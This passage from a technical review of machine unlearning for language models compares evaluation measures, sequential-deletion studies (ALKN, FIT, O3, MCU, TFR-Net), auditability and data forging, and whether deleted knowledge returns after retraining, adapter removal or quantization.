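| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

Gradient ascent causes three times as much forgetting as retraining and scores lower on privacy than the model with nothing deleted. SimNPO causes almost the same amount of forgetting as retraining and has by far the best privacy score of the three methods. Dorna and colleagues conclude that a method needs to detect when the model has returned to its default behavior and stop there.

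Their overall score, a harmonic mean of the three columns, still rewards excessive forgetting, because more forgetting always counts as better. The retrained model, which is supposed to be ideal, scores only 0.58. They acknowledge that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

### How reliable the measures are

Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen model from the first group a higher knowledge score than a randomly chosen model from the second.

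They then ran two checks on about 400 unlearned models, leaving out those that had lost much utility or that the measure did not count as unlearned. One check rounds the weights to four bits, which adds no knowledge, so a jump in the score suggests that the first score was wrong. The other trains the model on the forget set again. If an unlearned model's score rises twice as much as that of a model that never saw the data, the measure gets 0.5.

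| Measure | Faithfulness | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership attack based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength, which performed best overall, measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest word for word. ROUGE misranks about one in five pairs of models, yet many TOFU results for adapters, including those for UUE, COP and GRUN, use it to measure forgetting. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also used ROUGE to equalise forgetting between sequential and separate deletions before comparing the damage. Forget Degree combines ROUGE and probability, two of the less faithful measures, with token accuracy, which closely resembles a measure that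 scored 0.90.

The truth ratio is the most faithful measure, which supports TOFU's decision to use it. Its low figure under relearning means that models that seemed to have forgotten the facts often regained them much faster than a model that had never learned them.

These rankings may not hold for other tasks. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) rated 13 measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which processes images and text. The KS test, which Dorna and colleagues did not rate, had the highest faithfulness but was less robust than the truth ratio alone. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure word overlap, had the best overall scores. Neither study tested unlearning layers that a gate switches on and off.

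### A stand-in for the retrained model

All these comparisons need a retrained model, and a company that had one could use it instead of the unlearned model. Dorna and colleagues did not tune their methods for privacy because they considered it unrealistic for a developer to have a retrained model while choosing settings. They did use one for the final scoring.

For a large model, researchers don't have the original training corpus, so they fine-tune a copy on invented data without the forget set and use it in place of the retrained model. To create this data, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 personal profiles, 200 imitations of copyrighted papers and code, and 200 harmful texts such as rumours. Llama's low accuracy on these items before fine-tuning suggested that it had not seen them.

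Evaluating a sequence of unlearning requests requires a new retrained model after each one. Xu and colleagues avoid some of this retraining by interpolating FQ linearly between two measured values. They argue that any error affects all methods equally, so the comparison stays fair. But Forget Degree measures how close a method's F is to FQ, so an error in FQ can reverse a ranking. Suppose two methods have an F of 0.35 and 0.45. If the true FQ is 0.38, their Forget Degrees are 0.92 and 0.82, but an estimate of 0.42 changes them to 0.83 and 0.93.

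The stand-in covers only what the model learned during fine-tuning, a larger limitation that Maini and colleagues accepted by design. The stand-in and the model being tested start from the same base model, so both contain any knowledge from the original training, and comparing them can't reveal it. The "retrained" T5 in EUL's experiments has the same limitation. If Google's training text already contained some of the IMDB reviews, T5 keeps what it learned from them even after retraining on the rest of IMDB.

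Invented facts may also be easier to remove than real ones. The model learns them last, from a few hundred or thousand short texts in a uniform style. A real person's details may appear in several documents, in different words, and everything the model learned afterwards may build on them. Maini and colleagues think the test is still realistic for a private individual mentioned in only one Wikipedia article, since they expect most deletion requests to come from people who rarely appear in the training data. Xu and colleagues warn, however, that the stand-in may not behave like a truly retrained model and could mislead companies about whether a method is ready to use.

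### Variation between retrained models

Training is partly random, so two models that never saw the forget set can assign different probabilities to the answers in it. A difference in probability alone is therefore not evidence of leftover knowledge. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio partly for this reason.

A thorough comparison would therefore use many retrained models. A 2023 NeurIPS competition on unlearning ran training and unlearning on more than 500 copies of an image model and compared the distributions of their outputs for each example. Maini and colleagues consider this infeasible for language models, so TOFU compares one unlearned model with one retrained model.

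Forget Degree doesn't account for chance differences between retrained models. If one retrained model has an F of 0.40 and another has 0.44, the second scores 0.90 against the first, although nothing is wrong with it. Xu and colleagues list the retrained model at 1.00 with no spread because they compare it with itself. Without scores for several independently retrained models, nobody can tell whether an unlearned model at 0.90 has a fault. Chen and Yang average five runs on IMDB and three on SAMSum but don't report how much the runs differed. Chance can hardly explain EUL's 26.8-point gap on IMDB, but it could account for much of the 4-point gap on SAMSum.

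Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite this randomness as a reason why approximate unlearning is hard to audit, and they prefer exact methods.

### What an auditor can establish

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, make the stronger claim that no inspection of a model's weights can prove that it has unlearned something. They start from the fact that each training step moves the weights by the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Suppose a batch contains a deleted example with a gradient of 4 and another example with a gradient of 2, for an average of 3. Two examples that were not deleted, with gradients of 1 and 5, would have moved the weights by the same amount.

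If the company can find such a replacement for every batch that contained deleted data, training without that data could have produced exactly the same weights. Under a definition that requires only that the weights be reachable without the data, the model would count as unlearned before anyone had changed it. Thudi and colleagues call replacing batches in this way forging, and they did it approximately on standard models and datasets.

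A training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without the deleted data either. An auditor could ask for the saved weights and the batch used at every step, then recompute each step, but would have to allow a small error because results vary slightly across hardware. The company could then forge a log by taking the genuine one and replacing only the batches that contain the deleted data with others that give the same result within that error. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can show only that it ran a suitable procedure, and that this requires an outside party to examine the computation itself.

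Later work has narrowed the practical threat from forging. A forged gradient must match the real one in every entry, and there are millions or billions of them. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing attacks don't match closely enough, so an auditor can easily detect the fakes. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a replacement unless someone has engineered the data to allow it. Forging seems hardest for the data that people most want deleted, since few other texts would produce the same gradient as a particular person's phone number.

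These replies make logs more trustworthy, but they don't help an auditor who has only the finished weights. That auditor can still refute a claim of deletion, for example by getting the model to output the supposedly deleted text. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the text was deleted, because a better attack might succeed.

Comparing weights would be pointless for an unlearning layer, because the base weights are still the ones that the deleted data helped to train. A company could at most prove that it trained the layer as described and that the layer is active. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops zero-knowledge proofs for unlearning, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, and it includes defences against forging. Such a proof would show that the company ran the procedure, but not that the procedure removes the knowledge. For approximate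 methods, checking that still requires comparisons with a retrained model.

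## General capability after many deletions

A company that handles deletion requests for years needs to know whether its model can still answer general questions, do arithmetic and write sensible text. Researchers have tested models over sequences of 5 to 300 deletions. They used different data and tests, and some reached opposite conclusions about the same method.

### Five requests on TOFU

Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared their method, ALKN, with older methods, including EUL's unlearning layer. They tried to remove knowledge of 20 of TOFU's invented authors from Phi-1.5 in five requests, each covering four authors and 80 questions. At a constant learning rate, most of the older methods removed too much by the second or third request, so the researchers halved the rate after every request, reaching a sixteenth of the original rate for the fifth.

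| Method | Utility after request 1 | After request 3 | After request 5 | ROUGE on the fifth forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.985 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.331 |
| EUL | 0.484 | 0.455 | 0.394 | 0.506 |
| NPO alone | 0.484 | 0.465 | 0.382 | 0.403 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.323 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.477 | 0.349 | 0.081 | 0.103 |

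EUL kept more utility than any method except ALKN, but it forgot too little. Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider a ROUGE of about 0.35 sufficient forgetting, and EUL ended at 0.506. Its utility fell by 0.130, nearly twice ALKN's drop of 0.070.

The threshold of 0.35 may be too strict for this model, because Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 before it had learned anything about the authors. Compared with 0.44, EUL's score is only slightly too high and ALKN's is too low. Forget quality is clearer evidence against EUL. On the fifth request, EUL's p-value was 8 × 10⁻¹². With 80 questions, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.57 between its truth ratios and those of the retrained model. The gap was 0.69 for the original model and 0.26 for ALKN.

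The test may understate EUL's performance. Phi-1.5 only predicts the next token, so it can't use the masked-word term that Chen and Yang designed for T5. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also describe applying the older methods one request after another, which may mean they left out EUL's fusion step.

NPO has higher utility scores without a retain term only because it forgets less. After the first request, ROUGE was still 0.84 with NPO alone, compared with 0.38 with the retain term. Utility scores are hard to compare when methods have deleted different amounts.

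ALKN kept 87 percent of the model's utility over the five requests in this test, though Wuerkaixi and colleagues say in their introduction that it keeps over 95 percent. They also state that it lost less than 0.06 of utility over the five requests. That is true only if the loss is measured from after the first request, when utility had already dropped from 0.524 to 0.513.

### What a narrow score can miss

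Wuerkaixi and colleagues supplemented TOFU's narrow set of questions with a broader test called TRAVIS, which also contributes to their utility figures above. They had Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B generate 5,000 sentences, many of them starting from a few words of web text. They kept sentences that were highly predictable to the model, since these probably resemble its training data, and removed repetitive ones. They then chose more than 150 sentences per model by hand, on subjects from bullying to recursion in programming. In the test, the model continues each sentence from its first 70 percent, and ROUGE measures how closely the continuation matches the rest of the original.

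To see how sensitive each test is, they made small random changes to the model's weights and tested it again. The table shows the percentage by which the model's score on each test fell.

| Size of the noise | Loss on TRAVIS | Loss on TOFU | Loss on Harry Potter facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0% | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0% | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Noise that hardly changed the results of the two narrow tests did change the TRAVIS results, probably because ROUGE depends only on the words the model outputs. Suppose the model always outputs the token with the highest score, and noise reduces that token's lead over its closest rival by 0.5. A lead of 5, which makes the token about 150 times as likely as the rival, is large enough that the output stays the same, but with a lead of 0.2 the model outputs the rival instead and the rest of the sentence changes too.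 Fine-tuning on TOFU probably gives the right answers large leads, whereas an open-ended sentence has many plausible continuations. Damage could therefore build up over several requests before the narrow scores drop, and then many answers could fail at once.

Because the model wrote the sentences in TRAVIS, the test measures how much the model's behavior has changed, and an equally good continuation in different words loses points.

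Deletions also push the weights in particular directions, unlike random noise. When Llama-2-7B had to forget the text of three Harry Potter books in turn, ALKN lowered its TRAVIS score by 27 percent, from 0.764 to 0.562, and its score on facts about the books that it was supposed to keep by 34 percent. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered the two scores by 74 and 83 percent, and NPO with a retain term lowered both to zero. Noise had not changed scores on the narrow test of retained facts, but with ALKN and gradient ascent, nearby deletions lowered them more than they lowered TRAVIS scores.

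### Three hundred requests

Xu and colleagues ran a much longer sequence and used standard tests of general capability. Their method, FIT, changes the model's own weights and handles each request in three steps:

1. It splits the text into chunks and drops those that closely resemble earlier requests. A chunk stays in if leaving it out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request, so that two sentences differing only in a person's name don't count as duplicates.
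2. It measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the input vectors. If the reaction is weak, FIT trains the model on random labels, which is an aggressive method. It uses NPO for a medium reaction and NPO with a KL term on retained data for a strong one.
3. It switches off each layer in turn to see how much the loss changes, then updates only the quarter of the layers with the largest effect. In Llama-3-8B, that is 8 of 32 layers.

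The first step requires the company to keep at least the vectors of texts it has deleted.

The data are the 600 synthetic profiles, documents and harmful texts described earlier. Each request deletes one item, so 300 requests remove half. The table gives accuracy after the last request on MMLU, CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and GSM8K. The reference is the study's stand-in for a retrained model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | CSQA | GSM8K | Qwen3-14B: MMLU | CSQA | GSM8K |
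|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 65.97 | 70.02 | 58.83 | 79.99 | 81.33 | 84.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.42 | 19.57 | 0.00 | 45.29 | 25.14 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 62.17 | 68.14 | 47.08 | 72.35 | 77.64 | 69.30 |
| NPO | 58.35 | 58.49 | 50.81 | 72.14 | 72.48 | 57.85 |
| NPO with a KL term | 61.18 | 61.03 | 52.99 | 76.52 | 75.36 | 73.14 |
| ALKN | 62.17 | 69.54 | 57.09 | 77.40 | 78.26 | 74.68 |
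| FIT | 65.56 | 70.01 | 57.02 | 79.15 | 77.31 | 74.28 |

Guessing scores about 25 percent on MMLU, which has four options per question, and about 20 percent on CommonsenseQA, which has five. Gradient ascent reduced Llama's scores to the level of guessing. FIT kept nearly all of Llama's ability on the three tests and did better than ALKN on MMLU for both models. ALKN was slightly ahead on GSM8K for both models and on CommonsenseQA for Qwen, though these differences are about the size of the variation that Xu and colleagues report.

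Qwen's scores fell most on school mathematics. FIT lowered its MMLU score by less than one point but its GSM8K score by more than ten, and plain NPO lowered them by 8 and 27 points. A multiple-choice question like those in MMLU needs one good prediction, while a GSM8K problem needs a chain of correct steps. A model that gets each of eight steps right 98 percent of the time solves 85 percent of the problems, but at 96 percent per step it solves only 72 percent. When Xu and colleagues removed FIT's second step, Llama still scored 62.40 on MMLU but only 14.12 on GSM8K, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

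For some methods, the study's narrow score, Retain Utility, gives the opposite impression. It compares the model's performance on the retained items with the reference. Under plain NPO, Llama's Retain Utility was only 0.09, but its MMLU score had dropped by less than eight points. The model had learned the retained items last, from texts much like the deleted ones, so they were probably far more vulnerable to the deletions than knowledge from its original training.

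Damage doesn't always grow steadily with more deletions. With gradient ascent and a retain term, Llama's Retain Utility was 0.01 after 60 requests but 0.48 after 300, presumably because later training on retained data repaired some of the harm. A score from a single point in the sequence can therefore overstate or understate the damage.

Xu and colleagues left O3, the study's main adapter method, out of the three general tests because its detector didn't fit the fixed procedure of their test software, OpenCompass. O3's Retain Utility on Llama fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.63 after 300. Since O3 never changes the base model, this loss must come from the LoRA acting on questions it should have left alone. That would be consistent with O3's false alarms, which add up over requests.

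### Where the tests disagree

ALKN and O3 preserved general capability reasonably well in Xu and colleagues' test. Belieni and colleagues reran both methods to compare them with COP and got very different results over five deletion requests.

| Test | Model | Original utility | ALKN | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.599 | 0.004 | 0.576 |
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.667 | 0.040 | 0.639 |
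| RWKU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.497 | 0.156 | 0.062 |

On TOFU, ALKN had ruined the smaller model by the third deletion request and the larger one by the second. O3 kept nearly all of the utility but was weak at removing the targeted knowledge. On RWKU, which covers real people, O3 removed far more but lost most of the utility.

O3's forgetting on TOFU looks weaker on some measures than on others. On the 1B model, its final ROUGE on the deleted questions was 0.30, as good as that of NPO with COP. But Belieni and colleagues found that its exact memorization was still 0.84, compared with 0.97 before any deletion and 0.56 for NPO with COP. Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the true tokens before them. O3 trains its LoRA to refuse, which mainly requires changing how an answer begins, so the model can often continue as before when given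 the first few true words.

O3's detector could explain both of its results. If the detector misses questions about deleted knowledge, the LoRA acts too weakly on them, so the model keeps too much of that knowledge but loses little general capability. If it also flags questions about retained knowledge, the model refuses those too. Belieni and colleagues used the detector settings from TOFU on RWKU, where they may not have suited the data. *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) again found that O3 did little harm to general capability but removed too little knowledge. After 20 deletion requests, LLaMA-7B still answered 60 percent of the deleted arithmetic questions correctly.

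ALKN's collapse is harder to explain, and the evidence that model size matters is mixed. Plain gradient ascent reduced Llama-3-8B's Retain Utility to zero within 60 requests but took 180 to do so for Qwen3-14B, so larger models may hold up longer. However, ALKN worked in its own test on Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and Belieni and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model broke down sooner than their smaller one.

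They seem to have tuned ALKN with some care, trying 12 settings that included its published learning rate, the halving after each request and about the same five passes over the data. However, they chose the best setting on TOFU by the harmonic mean of utility and forget quality, which could favor a broken model. Forget quality is a p-value, and it can be tiny for a model that works. A run with a utility of 0.45 and a p-value of 0.00001 scores 0.00002, while a ruined model with a utility of 0.004 and a p-value of 0.5 scores 0.008, which is 400 times higher. They may therefore have passed over a healthier ALKN run.

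This can't be the whole explanation, because on RWKU they replaced forget quality with one minus exact memorization, and the best ALKN run still ended at 0.156. Another possible cause is the learning rate. Xu and colleagues used a general learning rate of 0.000003, less than a third of the lowest rate Belieni and colleagues tried for ALKN. If Belieni and colleagues wrote their own version of ALKN from the published formula, they may also have copied its apparent sign error, which would make the method select the wrong weights.

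Some competitors also have an advantage on the RWKU utility score, because methods with a retain term train on some of its questions. O3 doesn't have this advantage because it uses no retained data, and ALKN uses that data only to choose which weights to change. But lacking this advantage doesn't explain why both scored so far below the original model.

### Masking parts of a frozen model

Wu and colleagues' method, TFR-Net, also keeps the base weights frozen. It multiplies individual output channels (single numbers in a layer's output) by mask values between 0 and 1. For each request, it estimates how much each channel matters for the deleted examples compared with the retained ones, and turns down channels that repeatedly score high. It also partly restores previously masked channels that help with retained data and seem unrelated to any deletion.

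The researchers gave LLaMA-7B 20 deletion requests of eight examples each, all from one of three tasks. The tasks were arithmetic, OpenBookQA (school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). The first number in each cell is accuracy on the forget set after the last request. The second is accuracy on the other two tasks and on unseen examples of the same task, averaged over four checkpoints.

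| Method | Arithmetic | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 8.0 / 58.9 | 34.0 / 71.2 | 80.0 / 65.9 |
| O3 | 60.0 / 62.7 | 38.0 / 70.0 | 69.0 / 65.8 |
| TFR-Net | 0.0 / 51.9 | 27.0 / 70.3 | 55.0 / 62.4 |

TFR-Net forgets the most of these three, but the test counts lost arithmetic ability as successful forgetting. A model trained without 160 particular sums should still be able to add, so a model that gets none of them right after deletion has lost some of its arithmetic. In one variant, which ignored retained data when choosing channels, accuracy on unseen arithmetic problems fell from 61 percent after five requests to zero after twenty, while accuracy on BoolQ was still 78 percent. Averaging over the three tasks would hide most of that loss, and averaging over the checkpoints makes it look smaller still.

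On TOFU, nearly every method, even plain gradient ascent, kept the original utility of 0.341, but they also deleted almost nothing. The study's measure of privacy leakage, which would be zero for a model that matched the retrained one, fell from 28.13 before the deletions to 27.29 after TFR-Net, which had the best result.

Masking also leaves the model with fewer working channels. On BoolQ, the number of switched-off channels kept growing over the 20 requests, and restoring some of them only slowed the growth. TFR-Net cancels any update that raises the loss on retained data beyond a set tolerance and returns the model to its state before the request. This protects the model's abilities, but the company still hasn't carried out the deletion.

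### A hundred merged adapters

Wang and colleagues ran the longest test of small added layers. Their method, MCU, merges a separate LoRA for each request. They also tested Qwen2-VL-7B on VQAv2, a set of general questions about images that they did not use for training or tuning.

| Method | 20 requests | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term, one request after another | 53.7 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
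| MMUnlearner, one request after another | 76.7 | 74.3 | 48.0 |
| MCU | 77.8 | 76.8 | 76.8 |

The model scored 76.8 before any deletion, so MCU did no measurable harm to this general ability. With MMUnlearner, an earlier method for models that process images and text, the model scored nearly as well after 50 requests but lost more than a third of its score over the next 50, a drop that a test of five or even 50 requests would have missed.

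MCU did more damage to knowledge closer to the deleted data. After 100 deletion requests, accuracy on questions about people whose data was retained had dropped by 12.5 points when the model was given the document image, and from 94.2 to 75.2 percent when it was given only text. A company that deletes some customers' records from its model and then tests it only on everyday images would not notice that the model had become less reliable about the remaining customers.

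MCU gave identical results when Wang and colleagues reversed or shuffled the first 50 requests. Every adapter starts from the same base model, so no deletion starts from a model damaged by earlier ones.

### Requests and rounds

The number of requests says little about how much data a model has to forget.

| Study | Requests | Size of each request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues, TOFU | 5 | 80 questions | 400 questions |
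| Belieni and colleagues, TOFU | 5 | 40 questions | 200 questions |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 | 8 examples | 160 examples |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | 7 people | 700 people |
| Xu and colleagues | 300 | 1 item | 300 items |

Xu and colleagues' 300 requests cover fewer items in total than Wuerkaixi and colleagues' five, but Xu's test is hard because it requires many separate updates. Using gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, Xu and colleagues found that deleting all the data at once had little effect, but when they deleted it through successive requests, accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set fell rapidly within 25 requests.

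A company can choose how often it updates the model. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning through refusal rules, considers it impractical to update the model for every request and assumes that companies process requests in periodic rounds. At one round a month, roughly what European privacy law allows, 300 updates would take 25 years. But each round could then cover thousands of people, and none of these experiments deletes close to that much at once, let alone every month.

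## Whether the knowledge stays in the unchanged weights

The tests so far measure a model with its unlearning layer active. Anyone who runs the frozen base model without that layer recovers everything it knew about the deleted data. Belieni and colleagues raise this objection to O3 and note that CURaTE also leaves the targeted information in the parameters. The objection applies equally to EUL and every other method that suppresses knowledge with an added layer, but not to methods like S3T, whose adapters hold the data.

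### Who can take the layer away

If a company serves its model only through its own interface, users can't remove the layer, but the company and anyone who steals the weights can. An engineer could also load the base model without the layer by mistake.

If a developer publishes the base model and the adapter as separate files, users can avoid the suppression by leaving out the adapter. Merging the two into one file prevents this only if the original model never becomes public. This is less of a problem for a company that fine-tuned an open model on its customers' records than for the open model's developer, because the public version never contained those records.

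European authorities disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data, which determines whether a legal duty to erase such data applies to the weights. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. On that view, an added layer that reliably keeps someone's data out of the answers could be enough to satisfy the duty to erase it.

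The EDPB took a stricter position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, by any means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant. Under the opinion, authorities can also order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. An unlearning layer does little to help a model meet the anonymity test because the company can remove the layer in seconds, so a base model that fails without the layer probably fails with it too. Xu and colleagues, who developed FIT, warn that treating approximate unlearning as proof of deletion could lead to serious regulatory failures if someone can still extract the data.

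### Merging the layer into the weights

A company can answer part of the objection by merging the layer into the base model and deleting the original weights. With a LoRA, it replaces W₀ with W₀ + BA. Someone who has only the sum can't subtract the update, just as you can't tell from the number 5 whether it came from 3 + 2 or 4 + 1.

UUE's adapter could be merged too, although Wang and colleagues keep it separate. The adapter multiplies the output of the feed-forward network before it by a matrix U. If M is the last matrix of that network and z is the input to M, the adapter produces U(Mz), which equals (UM)z. A company could therefore replace M with the product UM and drop the adapter.

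An adapter with a nonlinear function can't be merged into the model's existing weights. Suppose an adapter adds max(0, h) to a number h. It turns 1 into 2 but leaves −1 unchanged, and no single multiplier does both. A company could still publish the model and adapter as one file, but anyone who examined the file could find the extra layer and bypass it.

A gated LoRA adapter can't be merged either, because the matrix has to be W₀ for one prompt and W₀ + BA for another. Merging would apply the adapter to every prompt. *MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for repeated unlearning in models that process images and text, describes a system that merges the adapter into a copy of the model. The copy answers prompts that need the adapter, and the unchanged base model answers the rest. Merging saves time here, but the system still depends on the original weights.

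Deleting the original model also causes a problem when more requests follow. EUL's fusion and MCU need the same base model for every request. A company that has deleted this model has to train the next layer on the merged one, which brings back the interference between successive removals of knowledge.

Merging the added layer into the original weights removes no more knowledge than keeping it separate, because both versions compute the same outputs. A low-rank update responds to only a few input directions, and for any input perpendicular to them, the merged matrix gives the same output as the original matrix W₀. The merged weights may therefore still contain much of the original model's knowledge of the deleted data.

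### Knowledge that returns after further training

Methods that change the model's own weights have a similar problem. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent with a KL term to make Yi-6B forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. This lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the learning rate. Briefly training the model on the same material again brought accuracy back to about 77 percent.

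This test alone is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because training on the deleted texts would also teach them to a model that had never seen them. However, training on other data, even unrelated data, also restored some of the performance, but more slowly. Longer sequences of deletions gave stronger evidence. With moderate settings, gradient ascent ruined the model's performance on both deleted and retained data, but brief training restored both. Prompting and rounding the weights could not restore such a model, so a developer relying on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. With harsher settings, the damage to both deleted and retained knowledge was permanent. The researchers found only one case that looked like lasting removal without wider damage.

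In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that unlearning adds a shared inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the deleted data at once. Under this hypothesis, further training on part of that data disables the inhibitor, so the rest comes back as well. With an unlearning layer, the inhibitor is a separate component from the start.

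They tested the idea on a simple classifier of points in a plane, which had to forget two groups, A and B. After the classifier forgot both together, retraining it on B alone raised its accuracy on A from 2 to 93 percent. They then tried unlearning in stages, first making the classifier forget A while training it to retain B, and then making it forget both. After this, retraining on B raised accuracy on A to only 30 percent. The protection worked in only one direction, because retraining on A still restored B. The 7-billion-parameter language model Zephyr showed a similar one-way effect when they combined staging with the unlearning method RMU.

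A company receives deletion requests in stages and keeps the data that nobody has yet asked it to delete. However, this method unlearns all the earlier groups again at every stage, which requires data the company should already have deleted.

### FIT's comparison of methods

Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to test how well FIT and other unlearning methods withstand further training and rounding of the weights. They assumed that an attacker doesn't have the deleted data, so they trained the unlearned models on retained data, unrelated data or a mixture of the two. In a separate test, they rounded the weights to four bits. They scored the results by Forget Degree, where a higher score means a closer match to their stand-in for a retrained model.

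FIT scored highest after training on the mixture and after rounding, and was competitive in the other two tests. O3, ALKN and NPO with a KL term kept moderate scores. Gradient ascent and training on random labels stayed near zero.

These scores don't directly measure how much knowledge returned. Gradient ascent scored near zero because it had already destroyed the model. FIT was already ahead of O3 before any recovery attempt, with a Forget Degree of 0.73 after 300 requests compared with 0.64, and that lead may explain some of its advantage in the recovery tests. The comparison also didn't include the easiest way to undo O3, which is to run the base model without the LoRA.

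Xu and colleagues argue that FIT resists recovery because it changes a quarter of the model's layers, chosen anew for each request, while a LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. The results are consistent with this explanation, but FIT's training objectives and its way of filtering requests also differ from O3's and could contribute to the resistance.

### How rounding can cancel an update

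Operators often round a model's weights to eight or four bits each to save memory and make the model cheaper to run. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scheme that rounds every weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a step. The step is the largest weight in the group divided by 128 for eight bits, or by 8 for four bits.

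Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.34.

| Precision | Step | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | none | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 8 bits | 0.00625 | 0.31875 | 0.3375 |
| 4 bits | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The change disappears at four bits because the weight would have to pass 0.35 to round to 0.4. Most unlearning trains all the weights at a low learning rate to protect other knowledge, which produces many changes this small. If nearly all of them disappear, rounding the unlearned model gives almost the same weights as rounding the original.

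Rounding the weights doesn't always erase small changes. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding steps 0.1 apart, a change of 0.02 carries one weight in five across a boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. The average change is still 0.02, so in this case rounding makes the update noisier without cancelling it. Whether the removed knowledge returns therefore has to be measured.

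Abitante and colleagues did this with a Llama-2-7B model trained to forget the text of the Harry Potter novels. They compared training all the weights with training a LoRA and merging it into the weights before rounding. Recall measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels match the original text, and utility measures how well it answers questions about related material it should keep. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

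| Model | Recall, unrounded | Recall, 4 bits | Utility, unrounded | Utility, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.8 | 69.6 | 51.1 |
| NPO with a retain term, all weights | 54.6 | 41.2 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| NPO with a retain term, LoRA | 22.7 | 20.3 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term, all weights | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.1 | 44.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term, LoRA | 0.0 | 0.1 | 62.2 | 50.3 |

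In this table, rounding brought back almost none of the forgotten knowledge, even when all the weights had changed, although Abitante and colleagues present the LoRA as a way to stop that knowledge from returning. Rounding mainly lowered utility, including that of the original model. The merged LoRAs kept more utility at four bits, perhaps because the researchers could train them at a higher learning rate and so make larger changes to the weights. The evidence for the LoRA was weaker on news articles. With NPO and a retain term, recall before rounding was 46.4 with the LoRA and 26.9 with all weights trained, compared with 56.9 in the original model.

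A company can avoid much of this problem by not merging its LoRA. It can then round W₀ and still compute BAx at full precision, so the update itself isn't rounded. However, an unmerged layer lacks the protection from removal that merging provides.

### Concentrating the change in a few layers

*Forgetting Only What Matters* introduced FOM-UL in September 2026. The method changes only a few of the model's own layers, to try to make the changes large enough to survive rounding. It scores each layer by dividing the size of its gradient on the forget set by the size of its gradient on the retain set. A layer with gradients of 6 and 2 scores 3, while a layer with gradients of 8 and 8 scores only 1, even though its gradient on the forget set is larger. FOM-UL updates the layers with the highest scores and adds the next one only if the model has not yet forgotten enough.

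The table gives ROUGE scores for how closely Llama-3.2-1B still reproduced the deleted answers on a task built from TOFU's world facts. SURE updates selected modules, and LUNAR redirects the model's internal activations.

| Method | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | not given | not given |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
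| LUNAR | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| SURE with NPO | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| FOM-UL | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Here rounding did bring knowledge back. At four bits, the model treated with gradient ascent scored as high on the removed knowledge as the unrounded original. FOM-UL scored much lower, but its score still doubled. SURE's score rose less and ended level with FOM-UL's. FOM-UL's remaining advantage was in retained knowledge, where it scored 0.20 at four bits, compared with 0.18 for SURE.

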